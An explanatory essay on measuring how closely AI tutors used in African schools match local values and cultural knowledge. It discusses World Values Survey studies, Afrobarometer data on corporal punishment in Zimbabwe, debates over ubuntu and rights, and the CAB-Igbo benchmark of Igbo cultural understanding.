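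Eren and colleagues then used software to search for a better instruction. The software proposed new wordings, scored each on some of the countries, kept those that worked, and tested the result on countries it had not used. The best version cut Llama 4's distance to 0.82, but none of the versions beat the simple line for Llama 3.3. With another model, GPT-OSS 120B, the improvement was large for many countries in the African-Islamic region and small for the United States, which was already close. A prompt that works on one model therefore needs to be tested again when the tutor's builder switches to another.

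Studies that use more of the World Values Survey also find that models do poorly on several African countries. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe a study that tested seven models on 64 countries and found the worst fits for Egypt, Libya, Myanmar and Bangladesh, and the best for the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland. An earlier study by one of the pair found a small Google model less accurate for Nigeria, Libya and India than for the United States and the Czech Republic.

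In their own experiment, Czolgowski and Iyasele compared an American, a Polish and a Chinese model with people in those three countries. None of the models did best on its home country. The Chinese model's largest error was on Chinese respondents, at a normalised distance of 0.44, which is greater than the distance for the reversed opinion in the example above. A developer's location is a poor guide to a model's values, which is a reason to test an African-made tutor as carefully as an imported one.

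Researchers often leave Africa out of these tests. Luther and Brown (2025) used a different questionnaire to test cultural prompting on eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. None of the six countries they tried to steer the models towards was African.

### The countries and people that the surveys miss

The latest wave of the World Values Survey, from 2017 to 2022, covered only eight African countries: Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya, Libya, Morocco, Nigeria, Tunisia and Zimbabwe. Ghana, Rwanda, South Africa and Zambia took part in earlier waves but not this one. Most other African countries, including Senegal, Côte d'Ivoire, Cameroon, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Angola, Malawi and Mozambique, were in none of the three waves that Tao and colleagues used.

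Ghana's distance of 3.91 therefore compares a model from 2023 with Ghanaians who answered the survey around 2012 or earlier. Opinions may have changed in either direction since then. The respondents were also adults, and the pupil in Tamale was not yet born, so the survey can represent her parents' generation but not her or her classmates.

Afrobarometer, a repeated survey of public opinion in more than 35 African countries, fills many of these gaps. It asks mostly about democracy, government, the economy and public services, so it is more useful for checking a civics lesson than advice about family. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of how well models predict people's answers, includes Afrobarometer among its 20 survey and experimental datasets.

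A model taking the SimBench test usually states what percentage of a group would choose each option. The researchers then compare the model's error with that of a guess that gives every option an equal share:

score = 100 × (1 − model's error / equal-share error)

The error is half the sum of the gaps across the options. In the example of the obedient child, the model's error is (30 + 10 + 10 + 30) / 2 = 40 percentage points. Guessing 25% for every option would give an error of only (15 + 5 + 5 + 15) / 2 = 20 points, so the model scores 100 × (1 − 40/20) = −100. A perfect prediction scores 100, and the equal-share guess scores 0. In practice, the team divides by the average equal-share error for the whole dataset, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero when people split evenly. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, this measure ignores the order of the options.

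Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models tested, with 40.80. Most scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Larger models did better, so more recent ones may have improved on these results. Extra computing time to think before answering did not help. The models were worst at predicting the answers of religious and ideological groups, which is a concern where Muslims and Christians share a classroom.

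Hu and colleagues also found that training a model to follow instructions improved its predictions on questions where people largely agree and worsened them where people are divided, which is another instance of the split-population problem. The training that turns a raw model into a helpful tutor may therefore also make it worse at detecting when a class or country has two opinions.

The overall score of 40.80 does not show how well a model does on African surveys. In the part of SimBench that covers whole populations, each dataset supplies at most 500 of the 7,167 questions, or about 7%. If a model scored 20 points lower on Afrobarometer than on the other datasets, its result for that part would fall by only about 1.4 points. A ministry choosing a model should therefore ask for the Afrobarometer result on its own, preferably for its own country.

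National figures can hide differences within a country too. *Implicit bias in digital health* compared models with surveys of attitudes to health and found that the models represented internet users better than people who are offline, and also did better for people with more education and higher incomes. A model could match the average Kenyan fairly well because it matches Nairobi professionals, but match families in Turkana poorly.

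### Whether the answers are stable enough to measure

These comparisons assume that a model has fairly stable values that a survey can measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested that assumption on five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 180 questions with answers from 15 countries, including only one in Africa, Nigeria.

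First they changed the form of the questions without changing the meaning. They listed the options from "very important" to "not at all important" or in reverse, and asked for either a number or the words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of the countries' average answers was 0.114. Changing the form often moved a model's answers by more than that. The order of the options could therefore lead a researcher to conclude that a model resembled one country rather than another.

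Indirect questions did not solve the problem. The team had GPT-4o rewrite job cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked the models which candidate they preferred. Preferences shifted on three of six cultural dimensions when the model played a career coach or a job applicant instead of a hiring manager. This makes survey results hard to apply to a tutor, because researchers usually have the model answer surveys as an average person, while a tutor's system prompt sets it up as a teacher.

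The answer options can also make a model appear to have an opinion. Earlier researchers had made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, for example ten in the United States or ten in Nigeria, and concluded that it valued lives unequally. Khan and colleagues found a similar ranking when they used a scale without a neutral option. When they added "no preference", GPT-4o chose it every time.

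Khan and colleagues also disagree with Tao and colleagues about cultural prompting. They told the models to answer as people from each of the 15 countries, then measured how far the models' answers were from people's across all 180 questions. With a handwritten prompt, the models' answers were on average about six times as far from people's as the answers of people in different countries were from one another. With an optimised prompt, they were still almost twice as far. By this measure, the average Briton usually answers more like the average Nigerian than a model told to answer as a Nigerian does.

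Part of that gap probably comes from comparing single answers with averages. On a four-point scale running from 0 to 1, the possible answers are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. If the Nigerian average is 0.5, the closest possible answers are 0.17 away, which is more than the typical difference between countries. Any one Nigerian's answer would also be at least that far from the average. Tao and colleagues also compared a model's single answers with national averages, so some of their distances may be too large for the same reason.

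Nguyen and Ahmad still found instability when they measured it more closely. They asked each question in 30 wordings, with a neutral, friendly or combative tone, and repeated one wording ten times to see how much the answers varied by chance. This noise was larger than the spread between models in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer on homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings. A change of tone moved Mistral 7B by 2.41 units on the map but hardly moved Qwen2.5 3B.

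These figures show that rankings of models are unreliable. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 2.39 units apart on the map, about as far as tone alone moved Mistral. A difference of that size is not a good reason for a school to choose one tutor over another.

The Western lean itself is more robust. Under neutral wording, all ten models with a position were on the same side of the map, and both the friendly and the combative tone moved them further in that direction on average. GPT-4 was 0.36 from Finland and 3.91 from Ghana, so the two countries are at least 3.55 apart. Even the largest shift from tone would not move a model from one to the other.

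The noise test is also of limited use to an African school, which would want to know how far the models are from its country's population rather than whether they differ from one another. If twelve models rated a practice between 8 and 10 out of 10 and the country's average was 2, the models would be hard to tell apart, but all of them would clearly be far from that average. Khan and colleagues accept that survey measures may work in particular circumstances. They recommend that researchers publish their plans in advance, so that nobody can pick the wording that gives the most striking result, and that others try to overturn the findings.

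Researchers still disagree about the cause. Tao and colleagues suggested that it could be skewed training text, the developers' values or the English prompts. Nguyen and Ahmad put more weight on the test itself, which consists of ten questions in English, because Chinese models gave similar results to American ones. They did not repeat the questions in Chinese or Arabic, so their results cannot separate the effect of language from that of training. Testing in English is less of a drawback for tutors used in Ghana or Nigeria, where much of schooling is in English, than it would be for a tutor that teaches in Kiswahili.

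### What a school can take from a survey score

Some of the survey questions are close to classroom matters, while others, such as rating the importance of God from 1 to 10, would not come up in a maths lesson. The question on children's qualities lets respondents choose up to five from a list that includes independence, imagination, obedience and religious faith. A model that picks independence and imagination might well tell the pupil in Lusaka to let the eldest daughter in her story put her own goals first. The questions on happiness and on signing petitions have much less to do with lessons, and a model's answers to them are hard to interpret because it does not have a life to assess or a history of political activity to report.

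We can still only guess how a model's survey answers relate to the feedback it gives students. *Rethinking AI cultural alignment* (2025) compared GPT-4o's answers to survey-style questions with its open-ended writing, such as news articles and scripts, for the United States, China, Japan and India. It concluded that a fixed map of cultures cannot fully describe how people and AI systems influence each other. Eren and colleagues warn that moving a model closer to a population on such a map may not make its behaviour culturally appropriate in a long conversation.

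A score is therefore most useful as a reason to examine the tutor further. If a model's answers on obedience and authority are far from those of Ghanaian survey respondents, teachers in Ghana have reason to read its feedback on essays about family especially carefully. They can learn little about the tutor from a close match, because its system prompt and curriculum documents may change its answers to pupils.

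The builder of a tutor can also name the country in the system prompt, which usually brings a model's survey answers closer to the national average. A closer match is not always better for pupils, particularly where most adults hold a view that would harm a minority in the class. The builder could describe local circumstances, such as school fees and shared households, without telling the tutor to adopt the average adult's opinions.

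A school or ministry could use the survey to test an AI tutor more directly. It would pick a question on which the model and local adults differ widely, such as obedience, and have teachers write 20 short compositions, in the style of pupils, that raise the issue. The tutor would comment on each one five times. Teachers who did not know the purpose of the test would then mark whether each of the 100 comments favoured the child's own wishes, favoured the family or left the choice to the writer.

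If 30 of the 100 comments favoured the child's wishes, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points either way, or somewhat more, because the five comments on each composition would resemble one another. But teachers would be judging the sentences that pupils read, and they could show the builder which ones to change.

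## Whose values a tutor should be measured against

A survey comparison measures how far a tutor's answers are from a population's views, but not whether they should be closer. If most adults in a country support something its parliament has banned, a developer who moves a tutor towards the majority view also moves it away from the law. A score is therefore good or bad only relative to a chosen standard. A developer or a ministry could choose the majority view in national surveys, the official curriculum, a community's own account of its values, or a minimum set of rights that no answer may violate. The tutor could also present several views without endorsing any.

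Whose values a tutor is measured against makes no difference for most of what pupils ask, but it matters for some questions, such as whether teachers may beat children. A twelve-year-old in Gweru, in central Zimbabwe, might well ask a tutor that after a bad day at school.

### Whether less Western models respect rights less

Asking for a less Western tutor doesn't settle whose values it should have, and it may have a drawback. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) tested whether models further from WEIRD populations give more answers that conflict with human rights. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, a label psychologists use for the populations behind most of their research. Five models answered the latest World Values Survey for the test.

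For each model, the researchers ranked the survey's 66 countries by how closely their people's answers resembled the model's. They compared this ranking with others based on schooling, industry, income and political rights, and with a list of Western countries adapted from the political scientist Samuel Huntington. They measured the match using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated.

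Three models (GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM) then checked every answer against the articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional texts: the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, the Arab Charter, and the human rights declaration of ASEAN, the South-East Asian bloc. An answer counted as a violation if at least two models flagged it as breaking an article.

| Model | Correlation with Western countries | Violations, Universal Declaration | Violations, African Charter |
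|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6% | 15.2% |

According to the study's abstract, the less Western models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate rights. These figures are percentage points, and they hold only in comparison with GPT-4. GPT-3.5, the most Western of the five models, had a violation rate close to Qwen's. Among the ten possible pairs of models, the more Western one had fewer violations in eight pairs under the Universal Declaration but in only five under the African Charter, which is no better than chance. Under the ASEAN declaration, GPT-3.5 had the highest violation rate of all, 16.7%.

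The gaps are also small. The survey has nearly 300 questions, so the 3.7 points between BLOOM and GPT-4 come to about ten answers. The researchers checked 150 answers by hand and found that the judging models were right on 91% of them. The models also misjudged most of the answers on which the two human checkers had disagreed. One such case was whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates anyone's rights or is a personal preference.

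Some of the answers counted as violations are factual claims rather than value judgements. The survey asks how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in the country's elections. GPT-4 and BLOOM chose "fairly often", and the judges counted this as a breach of the right to take part in government. A civics tutor that gave this answer in a country where candidates are fairly often prevented from running would lose marks for being correct.

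Other examples are more worrying. GPT-3.5 and BLOOM agreed that a man should know where his wife or girlfriend is all the time, a view most common in Kenya among the populations surveyed. Llama-3 and BLOOM agreed that a man who cannot father children is not a real man, a view most common in Zimbabwe. A developer who adapts a tutor to local opinion should therefore check it for sexism afterwards. Starting from a more Western model does not guarantee that a tutor will be free of sexism, since GPT-3.5 and Llama-3, both more Western than BLOOM, each agreed with one of these statements. All five models are older than those behind most current tutors. Zhou and colleagues also compared different models instead of making any one of them less Western, so differences in size or training could explain the results.

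### A majority against the law

Afrobarometer interviewed 1,200 Zimbabwean adults in March and April 2022. *Zimbabweans wouldn’t spare pupils the rod* (Ndoma and Moyo-Nyede, 2023) reports that 66% opposed "banning corporal punishment in schools" and 30% supported it, with a margin of error of three percentage points. Parliament had already amended the *Education Act*, which is available in the online legal library ZimLII, to say "Under no circumstance is a teacher allowed to beat a child." The amendment came into force in March 2020.

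The best argument for using the majority view as the standard is that it includes people whom nobody else consults. The interviewers met respondents in person and spoke the language each chose, so the result does not depend on what a company or professor imagines Zimbabweans believe. The main objection is that a majority may misjudge other people's interests. Here the people at risk are children, and the sample contained only adults.

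Contrary to a common assumption, opposition to the ban was higher among people with post-secondary education (75%) than among those with primary schooling or less (61%), and higher in cities (74%) than in the countryside (61%). The same survey found that 69% of adults wanted pregnant girls to be allowed to stay in school, as the law also requires. In Harare only 39% agreed, compared with 90% in the mostly rural province of Masvingo. A developer who measured a tutor against the views of a panel of Harare graduates would overestimate how harsh Zimbabwean opinion is on both questions.

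Survey answers also depend heavily on the wording of the question. Someone can dislike caning and still oppose a ban because it limits a headteacher's discretion. In an earlier Afrobarometer survey, a strong majority of Zimbabweans accepted physical discipline by parents, but 80% said that a man is never justified in beating his wife. A tutor's developer looking for "the Zimbabwean view of physical punishment" would have to specify who is punishing whom.

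Even with a perfect question, it is unclear what matching the majority would mean for a tutor. If 100 pupils asked whether the ban is right and the tutor reproduced the survey's split exactly, it would tell 66 of them that the ban is wrong and 30 that it is right. That is sensible for a program that simulates a population, but a tutor answers one child at a time. If the tutor always gave the majority answer, it would tell all 100 pupils that the ban is wrong.

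Majority views also change. Afrobarometer found that the share of Kenyans who reject physical discipline by parents had doubled since 2016, to 48%, so a tutor matched to the older figure would have reflected a consensus that no longer existed.

### What the curriculum settles

One advantage of an official curriculum is that somebody is answerable for it. Under Zimbabwe's Act, the education ministry's permanent secretary sets the curriculum for all schools, and that curriculum must as far as possible reflect the culture of the people whose languages the schools use or teach. Parents can object to a syllabus, as they can to an approved textbook. The curriculum leans towards the law on beating. The *Family and Heritage Studies Syllabus* (2019), which was for the youngest pupils and covered 2015 to 2022, lists protection from abuse and children's rights and responsibilities among the themes that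 run through the subject.

The objection to measuring a tutor against a curriculum is that a curriculum reflects the preferences of whoever is in power, as with China's politics textbooks. Zimbabwe introduced its Heritage-Based Curriculum in 2024, and its core values include discipline, honesty, patriotism and ubuntu, according to a ministry circular quoted in the Zimbabwe Independent. One critic told NewsDay that "no one was consulted". A tutor measured against this document would score well for patriotism, though a history teacher might reasonably want less of it.

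A list of values is also too general to answer the pupil in Gweru, since "discipline" could include caning or rule it out. The ministry's separate guidelines are more useful. In them, according to the Zimbabwean news site Pindula (2025), the ministry repeats that teachers may not beat pupils under any circumstances and asks schools to move away from discipline based on fear.

Giving the tutor the Act itself could mislead it. Section 69 still lets the minister make regulations on "the administration of corporal punishment", because the 2020 amendment left that wording in place. Section 68A, which contains the prohibition, refers to beating and never uses the phrase "corporal punishment". Software that searches the Act for that phrase could retrieve section 69 and miss the ban. Older web pages add to the risk, because before 2017 the rules allowed a headteacher or deputy to give boys "moderate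 corporal punishment".

### Ubuntu and the quarrel over "African values"

Zimbabwe's cabinet wants schools to produce learners who will "cherish and practise" ubuntu, as The Herald's *Cabinet okays Heritage-Based framework* reports. The word comes from southern Africa and is often translated as "I am because we are". The education scholar Lesley Le Grange, whom Milaras and McKay cite, defines it as awareness of one's own being and of one's duties towards one's neighbour.

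Supporters want to restore the standing that African knowledge lost in colonial schools. *Integrating Ubuntu Philosophy in Primary Classrooms* (2026), a study of Zimbabwean primary schools, presents heritage-based teaching as one way to do this. Ubuntu also gives schooling a purpose beyond the individual's exam results. A tutor guided by it would have no reason to treat an eldest daughter who pays her brothers' school fees as a character who has yet to work out who she is.

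There is a little evidence that teachers' priorities differ in this direction. For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Perspectives on AI Education*, Adejoro, Anuyah and colleagues interviewed six Nigerian and six American teachers about children's essays on the future of AI. The Nigerians focused on family, community and practical problems such as farming and health, while the Americans talked more about careers and personal development. But twelve interviews are too few to establish a difference between the two countries. The researchers had also chosen ubuntu, a southern African idea, as their framework before they began, although the Nigerian teachers were in Lagos, Kano and Enugu. Those teachers worked in fairly well-resourced city schools.

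African philosophers of education disagree about how much ubuntu can settle. Milaras and McKay trace one exchange in South Africa, in which Philip Higgs proposed a philosophy of education built on communalism, ubuntu and humanism, Ben Parker called it simplistic and detached from context, and Le Grange then judged both men's articles "fundamentally flawed". Yusef Waghid has defended a communitarian version, while Elrico Nakusera would rather begin with critical storytelling in indigenous languages. These writers have not agreed on what such a philosophy should contain. Most of them want Western and indigenous knowledge side by side, partly because a curriculum built on one supposed African essence would itself be a stereotype.

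Surveys support that worry. In Afrobarometer figures published by allAfrica, 72% of Tanzanians say that parents are never justified in using force to discipline children, compared with 53% of Ugandans and 48% of Kenyans. In Zambia, which borders Zimbabwe, Afrobarometer's *Zambians Overwhelmingly Disapprove of Domestic Violence and Corporal Punishment* found majorities against beating children both at home and at school. The Zambian survey is about a decade old and worded its questions differently, so Zambian and Zimbabwean opinion may be closer than it looks. Still, a tutor that presented any single view of caning as "the African view" would misrepresent millions of people.

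People who start from the same communal idea can also reach opposite conclusions. allAfrica's *Zimbabwe* (2026) reports that in October Edgar Moyo, the minister for social welfare, called on the whole society to end violence against children, "because children belong to every person in society". A village elder could accept that reason and conclude that any adult may discipline any child. People who start from individual liberty disagree about smacking too, so the problem isn't specific to ubuntu. Ubuntu can shape the reasons a tutor offers and the relationships it gives weight to, but a builder who wants a verdict on beating needs another basis for it.

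### Asking a community about itself

A community can describe its own values more fully than a poll can, because its members can explain how a value applies in a particular case and which cases matter to them. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, published in October 2026, Yao, Hwang and colleagues show what collecting such descriptions involves. They built a dataset, Re3Culture, with more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. No African community took part, so the method is the part that is useful for African tutors.

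Each participant chose a concrete question and kept it only after rating it at least 4 for importance, distinctiveness and realism. The participant then ranked the values at stake, wrote a reply and listed what a good reply should avoid. Participants did this from two perspectives, what they personally thought right and what they believed their community expected, and the researchers kept the two separate. In Gweru, for example, a father might dislike the cane but assume that all his neighbours approve of it, while several neighbours who also dislike it assume that he approves. A researcher who asked only about community norms would record unanimous support for the cane and miss these personal objections.

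Yao and colleagues found that a person's answers to a general questionnaire barely predicted which of two values that person would rank higher in a concrete case. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the shortfall may come from the software that translated people's own words into the questionnaire's categories, but priorities also changed with the topic. Participants gave more weight to conformity than to directing one's own life on law and rights, and did the reverse on personal life choices. If this holds in Zimbabwe, a pupil's parents could value obedience highly in a survey and still want a tutor to tell her that she may refuse an order.

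The main difficulty is deciding who speaks for the community. Yao and colleagues found that demographic groups within one culture differed by 0.306 on average on their scale of values, nearly as much as the 0.354 between cultures. A panel made up only of elders, or only of students who own laptops, would therefore misrepresent the community's values even if every member were local. Language models could not replace the missing people, because when the researchers had models play members of a culture, the answers varied too little and were generally closer to those of adults under 45.

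The method has a weakness too, because GPT-5.2 screened the candidate questions before any participant saw them. The researchers dropped those on which models gave much the same answer for every culture. This may do little harm for China or Japan, but for a district of Zimbabwe on which the models have almost no information, it could remove the situations that people there care about.

Mwesigwa (2025), in *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, objects to the more basic habit of defining a culture and then scoring models against the definition. The title refers to softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores for possible next words into probabilities. It gives a word with score z a probability proportional to e^z, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 67%, 24% and 9%. The leading option takes most of the probability, and Mwesigwa argues that something similar happens to culture when people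 mistake the most frequent expression for the appropriate one. Mwesigwa criticises the field's reliance on the World Values Survey and on Geert Hofstede's scales, which rate whole countries on traits such as individualism, and proposes beginning with "when is culture?", that is, in which relationships and situations a practice has meaning.

This short position paper has no scoring method that a ministry could use to compare two tutors. But its question helps with the pupil in Gweru. Culture may greatly affect how she can raise the matter without seeming rude, and whether she should go first to her mother, an aunt or the headteacher, though it has no bearing on whether her teacher broke the law. Local people could judge a tutor's advice on those points much better than anyone could by comparing it with a survey average.

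### A floor of rights, and several views above it

The case for a floor of rights is that it protects people who have no vote, such as schoolchildren, and leaves a tutor free to follow local values as closely as its users like in everything above the minimum. Zimbabwe's own parliament banned beating in schools, and End Corporal Punishment's *Country Report for Kenya* traces that country's ban to its 2010 constitution, although opponents often describe rights as a foreign import. The Herald's *Deviance*, a Zimbabwean essay subtitled "The case for the rod", pictures sticklers for human rights "hollering to high heaven". The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu, on whom Mwesigwa draws, argued that people from different cultures could not communicate at all unless they shared some universals. He named sympathetic impartiality, a due concern for others, as one of them.

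Somebody has to interpret the international texts, which is a harder problem. The Universal Declaration forbids "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment" but does not mention canes. Zimbabwe's lawmakers used nearly the same words and then added the sentence about teachers, which suggests that they did not trust the general phrase to be enough. They did not extend the ban to parents. End Corporal Punishment's *Country Report for Zimbabwe* notes that "reasonable punishment" at home is still lawful, whereas Kenya repealed the right to it in 2022. If the builder bases the tutor's minimum standard on national law, the tutor must give the pupil in Gweru one answer about her teacher and another about her father, and must change the second answer for a pupil in Kisumu. If the builder uses international texts, a lawyer or a panel of models has to decide what they imply, as in the study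 by Zhou and colleagues.

A floor of rights also doesn't cover most of what a tutor does. Neither ending of the composition about the eldest daughter violates a right, so a tutor could push every pupil towards the same ending and still pass.

Above the floor, a tutor might present several views and let the pupil choose. This suits a classroom debate, and the company doesn't have to decide what Zimbabweans should think. But someone still picks the views and their order. Yao and colleagues point out that existing collections of defensible answers often contain little evidence about which communities hold them, so a tutor could give a fringe opinion the same space as one held by two-thirds of adults. Presenting several views can also mislead when a question has a clear answer. If a pupil asks "Is my teacher allowed to beat me?", the legal answer is no, and a survey of perspectives would obscure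 it.

It would be better for the tutor to separate her question into parts. If she asks what the law allows, the tutor should state the rule for Zimbabwe, and an examiner can mark that answer right or wrong. If she asks whether the rule is a good one, the tutor can tell her that about two-thirds of adults opposed a ban in 2022 and give the strongest reasons on each side, including Moyo's communal argument. Local teachers could then judge whether people on both sides would recognise their views in the reply.

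She may also be asking because a teacher has just hit her. In that case the tutor should first find out whether she is safe and help her think of an adult who would do something about it. The law alone may be little comfort. The headteacher she would normally complain to may be the one who keeps the cane, and when parliament passed the ban, Human Rights Watch (2020) reported that corporal punishment affected an overwhelming number of Zimbabwean pupils.

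## A test of cultural knowledge built by Igbo speakers

Cultural knowledge is easier to mark than values, because people who grew up using an Igbo proverb can say what it means. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, October 2026) introduces CAB-Igbo, a benchmark based on this principle that covers the culture of roughly 30 million people in southern Nigeria.

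Native speakers and an Igbo linguist wrote and checked the test's 296 questions instead of collecting them from the web. There are 73 on food, 67 on festivals and religion, 58 on family, 38 on proverbs and oral tradition, 35 on social customs and 25 on funerals. One question is how a family interprets it when a kola nut, which hosts share with guests, breaks into exactly five parts. Another is why a family might bury a child without mourning rites. To answer it, a model has to connect the burial with *ogbanje*, the belief that some children die and are born again to the same mother. The team revised or dropped any question the speakers could not agree on. It also wanted to avoid outsiders' mistakes, such as a question in the earlier benchmark BLEnD about the main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria.

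### One proverb and its wrong options

The proverb "E kechaa n'obi eke na mkpuke" translates roughly as "after sharing in the *obi*, people share in the *mkpuke*." The obi is the central building of a traditional Igbo homestead, where the family receives guests, and a mkpuke is the house of one wife and her children. According to Uzor and colleagues, it means that people share resources first across the extended family and then within the nuclear family.

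"Nuclear family" is a loose translation. Amadiume's *Male Daughters, Female Husbands* (1987) describes households in the Igbo town of Nnobi in which a wife and her children had their own farm and ate from one pot. TalkBank's *Igbo Residence* similarly describes each wife's part of the compound as a separate social and economic unit. The smaller group in the proverb is therefore a mother and her children, but an English-speaking reader would probably picture a couple and their children.

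In the multiple-choice version, the model must choose between the correct meaning and three wrong ones. The question writers gave every wrong option one of four labels, so that a model's mistakes would show how it had misunderstood the culture. In the table, only the Western default example is paraphrased from the test. The other three are invented to show how such options work.

| Type of wrong option | The misunderstanding | Number in the test | Example for this proverb |
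|---|---|---|---|
| Western default | Applies Western assumptions, such as individualism | 292 | Everyone should get an equal individual share, whatever the family hierarchy |
| Shallow description | Recognises the surface but misses the meaning | 256 | Families have two buildings in which they eat |
| Ethnolinguistic substitution | Replaces an Igbo practice with a Yoruba or Hausa one | 174 | The emir receives his share before any family does |
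| Pan-African generalisation | Replaces an Igbo meaning with a stereotype about Africa | 166 | In an African village, everybody owns everything together |

The pan-African option is the hardest of these to reject because it is close to the truth. Both the proverb and the stereotype are about sharing, but the proverb puts one particular group of relatives before another, and the stereotype leaves out both the groups and their order. A tutor that made this mistake would sound respectful while teaching a pupil in Owerri, the capital of Imo State, something wrong about her own language.

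The actual Western option is much easier to reject. It calls for "equal individual portions, disregarding family hierarchies, to promote absolute egalitarianism", which few families in London or Chicago would accept either. Someone who knew nothing about the Igbo but had sat many exams would rule it out because of the word "absolute".

In the open version, the model gets the same question without the options and has to explain the answer in two to four sentences.

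### Picking an answer and explaining it

Eight models took the multiple-choice test. A native-speaking linguist then marked their open answers to 59 of the questions, about 20% of the total, without knowing which model wrote each answer. Each question came in three language versions, so for these 59 questions each model was asked for 177 multiple-choice answers and 177 open answers.

GPT-4o mini picked the right option on 87.0% of these items but gave a fully correct explanation on only 2.3% (4 of 177). Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, with 97.2% of options right and 26.0% of explanations fully correct. No other model gave fully correct explanations for more than 4.5% of items.

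Blind guessing can't account for a gap this large. If GPT-4o mini had chosen the right answer for the 2.3% that it explained and guessed among four options on the rest, it would have scored about 27%. Either something else helped it choose the right answers, or something prevented it from explaining them.

The wording of the options may have helped the models. In English, every model but one scored above 96%, including Llama 3 8B Lite, a small model whose open answers earned almost nothing for accuracy. Many of the wrong options probably resemble the one about absolute egalitarianism, since this model is unlikely to have a nearly perfect knowledge of Igbo funerals and kola nuts. A simple check would be to show a model the four options without the question. If it still chose correctly far more than a quarter of the time, the wording would be revealing the answer.

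The marking may also have been too strict. The linguist scored accuracy from 0 to 2, with 1 for an answer that was partly accurate or superficial. Gemini's average of 0.531 comes to 94 points over 177 answers, and 92 of those points came from its 46 fully correct answers. The linguist therefore gave part marks to only two of Gemini's answers, and to three of GPT-4o mini's. Most teachers marking 177 short explanations would find more than two or three that were half right. The linguist was instructed to choose the lower score when in doubt, and nobody else marked the same answers, so we can't tell how another Igbo speaker would have scored them. A more generous marker might have turned many zeros into ones. That would not change the 2.3%, which counts only full marks, but it would weaken the claim that the models know almost nothing.

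The linguist also scored depth from 0 to 2, and every answer got the same score for depth as for accuracy. Uzor and colleagues argue that an answer can't be rich if it is wrong. This explains why wrong answers got 0 for depth, but not why fully correct answers always got 2. In practice, accuracy and depth are a single score for knowledge, counted twice in a total out of 8. The other two scores are for language and for how well the answer suits the situation. GPT-4o mini averaged 3.15 in total, including 2.00 for language, so a school that saw only the total might mistake a fluent model for a moderately knowledgeable one.

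The small number of questions is less of a problem. Even if the three versions of each question count as one question, the margin of error on Gemini's 26.0% is about 11 percentage points either way, far smaller than the 71-point gap to 97.2%.

Other tests, with other markers, show similar gaps. For *Afri-MCQA*, Tonja, Anand and colleagues (2026) had native speakers of 15 African languages, including Igbo, write questions about pictures from their own cultures. When asked in English, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 78% of the time with answer options but only 38% of the time without them. CAB-Igbo's pairing of closed and open questions comes from *MyCulture* (2025), a Malaysian benchmark. *MyCulture* also makes guessing harder by including some questions with several correct answers, on which a model scores only if it gives all of them.

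Models may also hold knowledge that they fail to express. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) tested 18 open models on the myths of ten cultures. A small program that read the models' internal numbers identified the right answer 79% of the time. The models chose it from ten options 67% of the time, but wrote it unprompted only 26% of the time. In *TALES* (2025), models answered 77% of questions about Indian culture correctly, but misrepresented the same customs when writing stories.

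Gemini's results on CAB-Igbo fit this explanation. Its average accuracy score was 0.237 when the whole exchange was in English and 0.780 when it was in Igbo. Over 59 questions, that is a total of 14 points in English and 46 in Igbo. At most 14 of its English answers earned any credit, and at least 23 of its Igbo answers did, so on at least nine questions Gemini earned credit in Igbo but none in English. Unless the linguist marked Igbo answers more leniently, Gemini had the knowledge but did not produce it when asked in English. Uzor and colleagues conclude that the models "have not learned Igbo culture in any language", which is too strong for Gemini.

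### From English to Igbo

The models took the multiple-choice test in three versions: all in English, all in Igbo, and with an English instruction and an Igbo question. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on the full test and the average accuracy score on the open questions.

| Model | All English | English instruction, Igbo question | All Igbo | Accuracy of explanations (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
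| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 99.2% | 97.4% | 98.1% | 0.531 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.2% | 90.2% | 91.1% | 0.062 |
| AfriqueQwen 14B | 99.5% | 90.7% | 74.4% | 0.102 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 91.6% | 46.1% | 0.062 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96.4% | 86.7% | 86.6% | 0.074 |
| Llama 3 8B Lite | 96.8% | 53.7% | 64.8% | 0.006 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 60.0% | 51.5% | 0.034 |

The table leaves out the eighth model, GPT-OSS 20B, because its score mostly reflects a technical fault. The model reasons at length before it answers, and on 60.5% of the items it reached its output limit without returning an answer. Uzor and colleagues counted these blanks as wrong. The model got 97.0% of the remaining items right.

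Llama 3.3 70B had the largest fall, from 99.0% to 46.1%, though its written Igbo was nearly faultless throughout. Uzor and colleagues take the fall as a sign that the model is fluent but foreign. But it still scored 91.6% when the question and all four options were in Igbo and only the instruction was in English. It lost 45.5 of the 52.9 points when the instruction, and any persona description that came with it, changed to Igbo as well. The instruction told the model to answer in Igbo, choose one option and type only its letter. A linguist later found minor problems with its phrasing, and the researchers kept the wording for the record. Llama 3.3 therefore seems to have understood most of the questions but had trouble with the instruction for answering them.

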